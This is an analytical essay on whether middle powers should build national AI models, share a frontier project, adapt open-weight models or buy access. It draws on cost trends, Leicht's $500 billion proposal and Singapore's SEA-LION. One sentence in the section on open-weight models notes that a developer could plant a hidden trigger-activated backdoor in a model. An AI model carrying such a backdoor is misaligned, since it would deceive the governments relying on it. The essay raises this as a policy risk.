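# Whether Cheaper AI Training Makes National Models Rational for Middle Powers

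## Sovereign models and the two meanings of cheaper training

A sovereign model is a large AI model that a state can run, change and keep using without another state's permission. Most are large language models, which learn the patterns of written language from trillions of words and can then answer questions, translate, summarise documents or write computer code. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity* that all fifty top-ranked models come from the United States and China, which also control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the leading systems.

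Other governments have to decide how to get the technology, and the choice is widest for middle powers, meaning states with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI on their own. Examples include Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and the Gulf states. More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), and a handful have invested in their own computing. Some governments have also paid for models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026), a guide for governments, lists Switzerland's Apertus, Singapore's SEA-LION family and the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models. Whether such models are worth the money depends a good deal on training costs, which are rising in one sense and falling in another.

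### From training to use

Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. In pre-training, the longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Developers measure the work as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. Pre-training for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, used 14.8 trillion fragments of text and 2,048 specialised chips.

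Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a task, a language or a set of rules through a further, much shorter round of training on chosen examples. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests, and it costs money for as long as anyone uses the model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is a cheap way to catch up, but a follower cannot use it to take the lead because it needs a stronger model to copy from.

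A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Current examples are the models behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, though models don't stay at the frontier for long. The companies that make these models keep the weights on computers they control and sell access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it, so a copy on a government's own servers keeps working whatever its maker or its maker's government later decides. Developers of open-weight models rarely release the training data, as Lu and colleagues point out.

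Under these definitions, a state can have a sovereign model without training one from scratch. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes an existing model adapted to handle Welsh, counts any model "developed or adapted under national oversight" as sovereign. Whether a state can adapt a model depends partly on its licence. Singapore trained the first SEA-LION model from scratch partly because the licence for Meta's LLaMA-1 ruled out commercial use. Once other companies released strong models on easier terms, the SEA-LION team switched to adapting those. However, a state that only adapts foreign models depends on their developers for the next one. If those developers stop publishing weights, the state can keep its current model but may be unable to replace it.

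### Why governments want their own

The strategies compared in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) give five kinds of reason: national security, economic growth, better public services, leverage between the two superpowers, and national values. The security concern is often legal. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad, and in November 2025 a Canadian government white paper warned that such foreign legal claims put the country's data sovereignty at risk. The values concerned are usually language and culture. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI models, for example, serve the country's local languages, which global products cover poorly.

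Chatham House finds that only the United States and China seek dominance in frontier AI. The World Economic Forum describes the aim of most other countries as defensive, meaning that they want to limit the damage a dependency could cause. This may not require the best model in the world, which is why the price of a good one matters so much.

### Two prices moving in opposite directions

People who say that frontier AI is getting cheaper to train may be referring to either of two prices. The price of training the best model in the world is rising fast, while the price of training a model to a fixed standard, such as that of the best model of 2024, is falling fast.

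The November 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry's inputs, show both movements:

| Quantity | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times |

The three rates roughly fit together. If frontier training runs use five times as many operations each year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as many, the cost of a run should rise by a factor of 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4, each year. Epoch AI measures the chip trend over a shorter period, so an exact match would be luck. Better chips make each operation cheaper, but developers spend the savings and a great deal more on extra operations.

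Suppose that a frontier run costs $100 million today. If that cost grows 3.5 times a year, the frontier run three years from now will cost about $4.3 billion. A state that waits three years and then repeats the original run with the same number of operations, on the chips available then, will pay about $30 million. It would also need fewer operations, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing, which is called algorithmic progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the American AI safety institute MIRI, gives estimates of this saving that range from threefold to as much as sixtyfold a year. Three years at even the threefold rate would cut the $30 million to about $1 million.

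These sums are illustrations, too rough to use as budgets. Woodward and Rogoyski put chips at half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a model and research staff at a further quarter to half, and staff costs do not fall by a third every year. Growth at the frontier may also slow as electricity, capital and data run short. The direction of both trends is still clear, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined middle power can "always build last year's model", but that this model will lag whatever its adversaries may be using.

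If a state waits until a given level of capability is cheaper to reach, that level will also be cheaper for everyone else, including companies that publish their weights for free. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that governments can get near-frontier Chinese open-weight models at very low marginal cost, which weakens the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model. Cheaper training therefore makes a national model more affordable while also improving the free substitute. A government that builds anyway is paying mainly for things the download does not provide, such as the skill to make a successor or confidence in where the model came from.

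The low prices in the news also tend to cover only part of the work. DeepSeek V3's famous cost of about $5.6 million covers its final training run, which took 2.8 million chip-hours at two dollars each. The developer's total R&D compute also includes earlier experiments, the production of artificial training data, and models that are never released. Lu and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that development as a whole takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, which would put a project like DeepSeek V3 at roughly $7 million to $22 million in computing, before salaries. The difference may be larger at the frontier. Anton Leicht, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, calls the quoted figures "wildly misleading" as a guide for governments, because leading developers now also spend heavily on running their own AI coding agents to speed up research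 (Leicht, 2026, in *The Moonshot*).

### Four options

A government can build a frontier model with other governments, build its own model behind the frontier, adapt an open-weight model, or buy access to a foreign model.

Leicht's essay gives the most detailed outline of a joint frontier project. He imagines the European Union, Canada and Australia as the founding members, because no middle power could raise the money or withstand American pressure alone. He is sceptical of the idea and expects some readers to take the plan as proof that such a project could never work.

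*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, argues for the more modest goal of building a sovereign model behind the frontier as a fallback. The model would keep essential services running if a state lost access to foreign systems. American frontier models would remain the first choice while they were available.

A state can adapt an open-weight model by fine-tuning it or by continuing its pre-training on national text, and then run the result on domestic computers. It controls its copy and skips the initial pre-training, which is the most expensive stage.

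Buying access usually means connecting government software to a company's model over the internet and paying by the amount of text it processes. A government can also pay for a private copy in a cloud it has approved. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, at using frontier AI in their governments and economies, and that they should concentrate on this. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends combining import deals with some domestic capability below the frontier.

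| Option | What the state ends up with | Indicative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Build at the frontier with others | A share in a frontier developer | About $500 billion over four years (Leicht) |
| Build behind the frontier | A fallback model and the skill to train another | $8–14 million in computing for one "usable" model (a study of Brazil and Mexico, discussed below) |
| Adapt open weights | A controlled copy of someone else's model | Under $10 million per model, plus tens to low hundreds of millions for the computers to run it (Woodward and Rogoyski) |
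| Buy access | A contract | Little at the start, then a bill that grows with use (Lu and colleagues) |

The two figures cover different things. Leicht's $500 billion pays for everything a frontier developer needs, including chips, buildings and the purchase of existing companies. The $8–14 million comes from *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) and covers training a single model on efficient chips. The study calls such a model "usable", meaning good enough for important applications and for public audit, but well short of the frontier. Most plans for a national model fall between these two sums.

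Governments also combine the options. Neither Switzerland nor Singapore requires its agencies to use the national model, and both use commercial ones for routine work. Lu and colleagues add that a state can rationally buy now and build in a few years, simply because prices will have changed. They warn that waiting also delays a team's learning, since teams learn to train models mostly by training them.

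### What divides their supporters

Cost rules out training a frontier model alone for almost every middle power. Middle powers can afford models behind the frontier, and the dispute is about what else they could spend the money on. The British taskforce considered a "BritGPT" and decided it would be a poor use of public funds.

It is harder to agree on how much the gap matters. The lag between two models is the number of months since the frontier was at the follower's current level. The frontier premium is how much more useful the best models are than open or cheap ones. The premium can be small even when the lag is long. Woodward and Rogoyski think much defensive cyber work, such as sorting through security logs or reviewing code, does not need a frontier model. *Against Comparative Advantage* instead considers military competition and markets where a small lead compounds, in which a model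 a year behind may be worth little.

Whether foreign suppliers are reliable became a practical concern in June 2026, when an American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. Supporters of buying models propose using several suppliers and signing firmer contracts. Supporters of building them doubt that any contract would bind the US government, although a model trained at home will usually run on American chips.

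The capacity to build safely gets less attention than the other three. A government that buys from a leading company gets a model that the company has already tested by trying to make it misbehave. A government that trains its own model takes on that work. It needs evaluation, structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. It may also need a safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and advises ministers on their risks. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing, together with training people to operate and adapt the systems, costs tens of millions of dollars a year. For a model built well behind the frontier, that annual cost is higher than the cost of computing for the training run.

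## The case for building a national or shared model

Two essays from June 2026 argue for building, though their proposals differ greatly in cost. *Against Comparative Advantage* proposes a fallback model, while Leicht's *The Moonshot* plans a joint frontier project. Both writers doubt that the United States will keep selling its best models to allies on stable terms. They disagree about whether a model behind the frontier would help much.

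### A fallback behind the frontier

In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against going into steel. The country had little iron ore, a steel mill needed a lot of capital and skilled labour, and the nearest big market, Japan, already had the world's most efficient producer, Nippon Steel. The US Export-Import Bank followed that advice and refused a loan to the Pohang Iron and Steel Company (POSCO), but South Korea built the mill anyway. By 1985 POSCO was making steel more cheaply than Nippon Steel and at about a third of US Steel's cost. In 1991 the World Bank acknowledged that it had not expected South Korea to succeed.

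*Against Comparative Advantage* opens with this story because middle powers now hear similar advice about AI, that they should specialise in what they already do well because they lack the chips, money and researchers. The essay responds with dynamic comparative advantage, the idea that a country's strengths come partly from earlier investment, so a government can sensibly back an industry in which the country is weak today.

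POSCO's success shows that this kind of advice can be wrong, but one case picked with hindsight is little evidence of how often such bets succeed. Steelmaking also changed more slowly than AI does. A mill that matched the best in the world in 1981 could go on selling its output for years, whereas a model that matches the best of one year may have free competitors the next. POSCO's history is a better argument for keeping a team together over many years than for paying for any single model.

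The rest of the essay tries to rule out the alternatives, beginning with reliance on American companies, and treats access as a matter of degree. Anthropic and OpenAI already limit some cyber security and life sciences systems to customers they have approved. They also restrict access to stop rivals distilling their models, and Anthropic has tightened its checks on research organisations and start-ups. On a trip to Japan, the US Treasury Secretary reportedly told the government which Japanese banks would get Anthropic's Mythos model. Once companies can approve customers one at a time, the US government has many ways to slow or downgrade a country's service without cutting it off.

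Open-weight models may become a less dependable alternative to building a national model. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed partly because it had crossed the company's own safety thresholds, and by June 2026 Alibaba had stopped publishing the weights of its newest Qwen models. American companies also have little reason to give away models as good as the ones they sell. Chinese models carry a further risk, because a developer could train a model to behave normally until it meets some trigger, and researchers have no dependable way to find such a backdoor. These arguments apply to the next generation of open models and to military and intelligence work where a model's origin matters.

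Under the proposed alternative, each country would set up a state-backed lab with support from domestic companies that don't want to depend on American suppliers, much as SoftBank, Sony and Honda support Japan's National Foundation Model Initiative. The lab would gather researchers and chips from domestic developers that were struggling on their own. It would publish its models, and companies and security agencies would use their private data to build specialised systems on top of them. Countries would start separately, because they would have to agree on who pays and who benefits before opening a joint lab, but they could merge their labs later.

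The lab would aim to "extend the open-source frontier", meaning its models should beat the best open-weight models in the world, including the Chinese ones. The $8–14 million model in the study of Brazil and Mexico would fall far short of that. A fallback at this level would need a standing research programme, and the essay does not estimate what one would cost.

A national model kept as a fallback could also pay for itself without being used. Suppose that frontier access is worth $10 billion a year to a country and the best free model is worth $7 billion. The country should then accept any price up to $3 billion a year for access. If it builds a national model worth $8 billion a year, that ceiling drops to $2 billion, saving the country up to $1 billion a year. The saving will be smaller if American companies compete on price, since they then cannot charge anything near the ceiling. A better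 fallback also helps when the US government threatens to withhold access, because the country has less to lose by refusing its demands. In both cases, a national model strengthens the country's bargaining position only to the extent that it is better than the free model, except in work for which the free model is not trustworthy enough.

### A frontier project shared between governments

Leicht assumes that the best models will give their owners a decisive economic and military lead, and that the United States won't reliably share them. He isn't certain of either assumption, but he thinks the evidence for both is growing. He argues that if both are true, a state needs its own frontier model, however much it costs.

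Leicht thinks the realistic founding members are the European Union, Canada and Australia. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, he gave an ideal list that also included the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan. He doubts those three would join, because they still hope to do better through their own relationships with Washington. The US government could also try to persuade members to leave, for instance by offering one of them data centres and an exemption from export controls. To prevent this, members would hand over most of their money and infrastructure at the start and could not take it back.

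Recent diplomacy suggests he is right to worry. Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories. Japan and South Korea signed early, and the EU joined in late June 2026 after France initially opposed it. Brookings concludes that middle powers still fall back on frameworks convened in Washington when they have not built their own. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) is more hopeful about Britain and urges it to help bring other middle powers together.

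The developer would be structured like a private company, because Leicht thinks only this structure has ever produced a frontier model. A small group of leading researchers would run it. It would absorb teams, but not management, from companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Each government would appoint a "czar" of roughly ministerial rank, with expert staff, to translate between politicians and researchers and keep officials out of technical decisions. Governments would own the company at first, on the model of Airbus, and could sell part of it later.

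Leicht's four-year budget breaks down as follows:

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, installed in data centres | 275–300 |
| Compensation to voters, industries and regions that might turn against the project | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented and requisitioned computers to use until the data centres open | 25 |
| Purchase of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity, power plants and grid connections | 13 |
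| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Sum of the items | 486–511 |

Chips and the buildings that house them account for more than half of the total, at $92,000 to $100,000 per installed chip. That includes a premium for inexperience, and Leicht warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be far off. The project could not attract people with shares that might soar in value, so it would pay cash, and $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff comes to more than $3 million per person per year. The pay bill includes $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, which looks too high because at his assumed $5–8 million a year each they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years, though the difference is small compared with the bill for chips. The budget has no separate item for safety testing.

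The US government could block chip exports even if the coalition had the money to buy the chips. Leicht proposes guarding against this by jointly threatening to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. He admits that this would use up the coalition's best leverage, which it could otherwise trade for access to American models.

If all went well, the project would have its first model within months of its first data centres opening, and that model would be a few months behind the frontier. The project might reach the frontier about two years after launch. Leicht gives little evidence for that schedule, and his own examples count against it. Meta has struggled despite its wealth, and xAI now rents computers to Anthropic.

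Leicht doesn't expect governments to try to build frontier AI. He proposes the budget partly to test whether they are serious, because he thinks officials who promise frontier AI for a small fraction of the price are engaging in "sovereignty theatre". He told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, and that by the time governments had agreed on $600 billion the project might need a trillion. For now he prefers deals in which a country hosts data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. He would back the project if the US blocked such deals and politicians were willing to pay.

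### The objection to half measures

Leicht thinks a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the frontier would fail whatever the United States does. If the US government keeps the best models for itself and a few favoured buyers, and those models decide economic and military contests, a follower's model would be too weak to help. Its developers would also find it harder to keep up, because they could not study or distil models they could not use. If American companies instead go on selling their best models to everyone, a government would do better to buy them and spend the savings on putting them to use.

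He told 80,000 Hours that a developer that does its own research and finishes four months behind the leader spends almost as much but never has the best product to sell. Copying is cheaper, but it works only while others can see what the leading developers are doing.

The dilemma depends on access being all or nothing and on every use needing the best model. Events in 2026 did not fit that picture. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, written with two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, recounts how Anthropic extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The export-control order of June 2026 followed less than two weeks later, and the US government afterwards lifted it. The authors sort possible futures by the speed of progress and the size of the frontier premium, and "tiered access" is one of their four scenarios. Needs differ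 as well: sorting security logs tolerates a gap that a contest between rival cyber forces may not. Combining levels of access with kinds of use gives six cases:

| American models on offer | Uses that tolerate a gap | Uses that a small gap can decide |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | The fallback sits idle | The fallback sits idle |
| Older ones only | An older American model will usually do | The fallback helps only if it beats the older models on sale |
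| None | The fallback keeps services running | The fallback limits the damage, but the state is still behind |

Leicht's objection holds in the top row and in much of the right-hand column. It is weakest at the bottom left, where a state has lost all its American models and needs to keep ordinary services going. The middle row supports a fallback less than its advocates might hope, because an outage that leaves older models available doesn't call for a national model. The June order left Anthropic's older models on sale, and Leicht himself jokes about researchers switching back to one of them, Opus.

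Even after a complete cut-off, the government could use the open-weight model already running on its servers instead of a national fallback. The national model is worth its cost if it is clearly better than that one, or if the government doesn't trust the open-weight model with the work. *Against Comparative Advantage* weakens its case by recommending a fallback for fields where small differences in capability matter, because a model behind the frontier helps least in those fields. The argument is stronger for translation, record-keeping and routine software, which have to keep working but don't need the best model.

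Leicht concedes that domestic followers reduce American leverage a little, give governments secure access for uses that don't need a frontier model, and let them train a model further on data they would not share. He wants governments to encourage such companies through ordinary economic policy, and opposes only a large public project to create one. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about price. On the terms Leicht accepts, spending a few tens of millions of dollars on a model that protects essential services is easy to defend, but spending billions on a lab that aims to lead the open-weight field is much harder.

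His warning about the American reaction applies most to that larger lab. If allies reliably published models four months behind the frontier, he told 80,000 Hours, American security agencies would have only four months before anyone in the world could use the same capabilities. American companies would have the same four months to earn back their costs. A government could soften the American reaction by keeping its model's weights private, but would then give up the worldwide adoption that *Against Comparative Advantage* counts among the benefits.

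### Other proposals for pooling

The best-known plan for a joint project before Leicht's was *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo with 29 authors, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, so countries save money by sharing that cost. Each country can then print its own copies by running the shared model on its own computers.

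The memo projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. Ten equal partners could share the 2028 run for $660 million each. But staying at the frontier takes many runs and experiments, and Leicht's project would cost the same ten partners $50 billion each. Abecassis and colleagues expect to spend much less because they would not try to match American scale. They would focus on reliability and new methods, and they point to DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that came close to the frontier at lower cost. Leicht calls bets on new methods long shots, since a company with far more chips would probably find a better method first.

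Two of the memo's claims about resources look weaker on inspection. The first is that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left for American companies years ago, and the project would have to persuade them to return. The second is that Europe would have five "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Together they would hold about a sixth of the chips in Leicht's budget, and Europe only opened the bidding in July 2026. The EU plans to contribute €10 billion, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion programme was committed.

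Abecassis and colleagues take a position close to Leicht's on half measures, although they describe the investment as "not all-or-nothing". They argue that a project that missed the frontier would still leave its members with trained researchers, good data sets and cheaper applications, but that only a model competitive with the frontier would protect them from depending on the US and China or falling behind them. But they count the by-products as a reason to start, whereas Leicht thinks governments could get most of them for less.

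Other proposals are for something less ambitious than a frontier developer. An op-ed in the Taipei Times (2025) called for an "Airbus for AI", an international lab that would pre-train a family of open base models and give them away as a public utility. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* sets out the plan in more detail and argues that separate national efforts struggle because scale favours the largest companies at every stage, from data to deployment. Leicht uses the Airbus comparison differently, to describe states owning a company that sells its product. An open lab would earn less than such a company, but it would avoid most of the disputes over ownership.

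In *The Future's Not Set*, the Substack writer guywj agrees with most of Leicht's essay but wants the allies to start by pooling what the AI industry needs from them, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory and Canadian energy, and bargaining together for access to American models. If the bargaining failed, the alliance could then build a model. If the alliance fell apart, its members would have found out that it couldn't hold together without spending $500 billion.

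This order of work is sensible, but it has two drawbacks. If Leicht is right about prices, a year of negotiation would add at least $200 billion to his budget. The leverage may also be weaker than it looks. guywj admits that the Netherlands gained almost nothing from being home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, because the US could press it on trade and security. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues more generally that a chokepoint helps only a state that can endure American retaliation.

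European governments have begun two modest shared projects. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium* (2026), a group led by the Italian company Domyn will build an open model covering all 24 official EU languages. The competition called for more than 400 billion parameters, but that doesn't show how good the model will be. The project resembles the Airbus plan's open base models more than a frontier developer.

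The second began in December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research lab that combines public computers with private money, founded by the European Commission with Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts initial funding at more than €1 billion, with work due to start in the second quarter of 2027. Leaving aside the public computing time, €1 billion is about a quarter of one per cent of Leicht's budget.

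A non-profit of this size makes more sense as a bet on research than as a rival to OpenAI. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative*, an analysis of an EU plan with a similar structure, argues that non-profit status frees researchers from commercial pressure to release products and lets them try methods that companies neglect. The member states will still need a model for everyday use, whatever the researchers find.

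## The case for buying access and adapting open models

A government can avoid most training costs by buying access through several overlapping deals, as Leicht recommends in *Import Imperatives*, or by adapting open-weight models, as Singapore does. Other writers argue that governments should spend the savings on getting AI into everyday use, or on industries where their countries are already strong.

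### Importing the best models

Leicht thinks middle powers will need AI about as good as their rivals' in at least some fields. He expects companies with weaker systems to lose business in the most competitive markets, and attackers to get near-frontier tools from stolen or open models. He also argues that public offices with weaker tools may be unable to keep up as companies and campaigners use AI to write regulatory filings and legal challenges.

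Leicht worries that a national model behind the frontier would fail slowly. A government that has put a few hundred million dollars into a developer will be tempted to wait another year, and to treat the project as its answer to every warning. It may also push agencies and companies to use the product. In France, for example, Leicht complains that civil servants lose the first five minutes of each meeting to a domestic video-call system before giving up and phoning. That is thin evidence. Switzerland and Singapore have avoided the problem by leaving their agencies free to use other models.

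Ordinary purchasing doesn't satisfy him either. Most imported AI now arrives through subscriptions, pay-as-you-go connections and downloads, and suppliers can change their prices and products at short notice. Leicht wants governments to sign framework agreements with the main developers. These would cover the state's own supply and set minimum terms for the contracts that domestic companies sign. He matches different protections to three levels of risk:

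| Risk | What the supplier does | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | Raises prices or stops offering the full-strength model | Software that lets an agency swap one model for another, and data centres that don't depend on one developer |
| Rationing | Diverts scarce chips to its home market or its own training runs | Contracts with data centres in several countries, and some domestic computing |
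| Cut-off | Stops the service | Secure domestic data centres for national security work, and a developer behind the frontier in an allied country |

He wants many sources of AI service because countries cannot stockpile it as they can oil. The fallback in the last row need not be a national project, since several European allies could share a company such as Mistral. He warns that a country running its whole economy on home-built models in peacetime would go broke before an emergency came.

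An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2026) similarly argues that restricting one model achieves little against a government that can switch to others. That is true of an order against a single company, like the one against Anthropic in June 2026, but it would not be true of a rule covering every American developer, because the only other frontier suppliers are Chinese.

Leicht prefers data-centre deals. He told 80,000 Hours that a country could offer about a gigawatt of capacity, ready within one to two years, if the developer promised to release its models there whenever it released them in the United States. He knew of no existing deal that included such a guarantee. He would sign with companies rather than the US government, because talks with Washington tend to spread into other subjects. For example, the US government brought food safety standards into negotiations over its technology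 deal with Britain. A developer with data centres abroad would also have a reason to lobby against export restrictions. Forethought, a research organisation, likewise considers access to frontier AI the biggest lever that middle powers have, and wants them to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies.

Supporters of building national models doubt that such a promise would hold. *Import Imperatives* describes a complete cut-off as a "nuclear option" that would wreck the exporting country's credibility. Yet a few months later the June order came close to a complete cut-off, for domestic reasons. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Brookings reports that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so American customers lost the models too. Leicht admits that his guarantee would not have helped.

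The Commerce Department lifted the order less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A government with a second supplier could have coped with an interruption of that length, so the episode is a better argument for several contracts than for a national model. But it damaged the idea that commercial interest would restrain Washington. Leicht wrote that weekend that no economic incentive truly binds such an administration, though he still thought access deals were the best option. A month earlier, he had warned in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that frontier access would soon be "scarce and selective".

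### Adapting an open-weight model

Adaptation usually consists of continued pre-training on text in the national languages, followed by fine-tuning. Both stages change the model's weights, so it can gain vocabulary, grammar and local knowledge. It keeps its basic design and most of what it learned from the original data.

Neither stage is ideal for teaching a model the law, because statutes change and a model can recall them incorrectly. Lu and colleagues suggest it may be safer to leave the weights unchanged and use retrieval, in which software finds the relevant documents for each question and the model answers from them. They cite a legal chatbot that New York City built for more than $600,000 and shut down after it gave unreliable advice.

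Singapore's SEA-LION project shows how adaptation works for languages. The team trained its first models from scratch as small proofs of concept, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. It then gave up full pre-training, partly because other developers were training on ever more text, while a government team could use only text it had a legal right to.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the latest version, which starts from Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter open-weight model from the American chipmaker Nvidia. The team continued its pre-training on 33.5 billion fragments of text, about a quarter of one per cent of the amount used to train DeepSeek V3. The text included questions and answers in Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil and Vietnamese, and passages in a dozen languages paired with English translations. The team added code, mathematics and reasoning problems so that the model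 would keep those skills. This stage took a little under eight days on 32 chips.

In the next stage, a form of distillation, the team gave the model tasks and trained it to write more like a much larger Nvidia model, which scored its answers fragment by fragment. This took a day on about 110 chips. At two dollars per chip-hour, the computing for both stages would cost less than $20,000, excluding salaries, data collection and failed experiments.

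The team tested the result on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own benchmark, which covers seven of the region's languages:

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| All seven | 49.3 | 63.4 |

The gains are largest in the languages where the original model was weakest, and small in Indonesian, which it already handled well. Countries that work mainly in English or French can therefore expect less from this kind of training, and their reasons to adapt a model are more about control and private data. SEA-HELM tests only regional languages, so these scores would not show whether the model got worse at English or programming.

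More training does not guarantee a better result. The team gave a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model more than four times as much text, but its overall score rose by only about five points. In Malay, Thai and Vietnamese, it did worse on general knowledge questions than the model it started from.

An adapted model inherits some weaknesses from its base model. The team kept Nvidia's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into pieces before a model reads it, because replacing it would have meant changing parts of the trained model. In tests on the smaller model, that tokenizer cut Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many pieces as SEA-LION's previous one. The model can therefore take in less Tamil at once and needs more computing to answer in it. The team thinks this is one reason Tamil and Burmese still trail the other languages, and that more data may bring diminishing returns.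 A team that pre-trains its own model can design the tokenizer around its languages, which is a technical advantage of building.

Companies may stop publishing weights, which is the usual objection to adapting, but SEA-LION has at least shown that a team can change suppliers. It adapted Meta's Llama for version 3, and *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper about another Southeast Asian model, reports that version 4 used Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Licences have also become more permissive. ORF Middle East, a think tank, notes that DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to modify and sell them.

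However, all of those suppliers are American or Chinese. *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that Nvidia gains from cheap models because they help to sell chips, but it has to avoid competing with its AI company customers. If all releases stopped, Singapore's next model would have to come from a team that last pre-trained one from scratch in 2023. Lu and colleagues call this loss of practice "capability debt". They suggest limiting it with small training runs and national benchmarks, which cost far less than a full model.

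Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open models "significantly better" than reliance on foreign proprietary ones, though still a dependence. Its paper on middle powers recommends four strategies: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with other states, and hedging. A government that hedges would adapt several open models, require its suppliers' systems to work together, and build its own capacity only in critical areas such as defence, essential infrastructure and sensitive public services. Chatham House also advises keeping money in reserve and negotiating replacement contracts before a supplier fails. It thinks hedging suits countries like Singapore and Japan, which have the technical staff to manage several suppliers, but warns that the United States, China and Europe may all be suspicious of a government that buys from all of them.

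The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, also argues that middle powers can compete without building frontier models by using open-source AI. In a foreword to one of the institute's reports, Ukraine's government describes fine-tuning a national language model during wartime.

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that a US-led system could become central to the world economy if frontier models pull away from open ones, but that the stakes would be lower for many countries if open models keep up. A government that expects frontier models to pull away has more reason to secure access to foreign ones, while one that expects open models to keep up can rely more on adapting them. Adapting open models is cheap enough that a government unsure which will happen can do both.

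### What the same money buys

The opportunity cost of a national model is the best other use of the money, chips and people it requires. Lu and colleagues report the computing used for two 70-billion-parameter models. Switzerland's Apertus, trained from scratch, took about 6 million chip-hours, while the version of SEA-LION adapted from Llama took about 76,000.

At two dollars per chip-hour, Apertus would have cost $12 million in computing and SEA-LION about $150,000. A government with $12 million could do ten adaptations like SEA-LION's and have more than $10 million left. If a commercial AI subscription costs $20 a month, the remainder would buy subscriptions for more than 40,000 civil servants for a year.

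The comparison makes adaptation look slightly better than it is. The Swiss team chose its own training data, respected the rights of the data's owners and published the results, whereas an adapted Llama still depends on whatever data Meta used. Switzerland also already had the supercomputer, so it mainly gave up other research the chips could have done. The $12 million is a small sum for a rich country, and the opportunity-cost argument is much stronger against a lab that spends billions.

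Supporters of adoption want the money to go to users. Leicht and Ball argue that middle powers have working economies and bureaucracies to transform, and should not wait for "a sovereign solution that never arrives". An analyst's report covered in TechRadar's *Countries building national LLMs for ‘AI sovereignty’ are ‘doomed,’ analyst says* recommends South Korea's vouchers, which help businesses and services pay for AI. Oxford Economics has modelled how much productivity Asia-Pacific countries could lose if building domestic AI slows adoption, though its ties to a group called the AI Adoption Initiative are a reason for caution.

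South Korea is an awkward example for this argument because it also pays domestic groups to build national models, so a country of its size can evidently fund both approaches. Brookings reports that four Korean models from the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable models.

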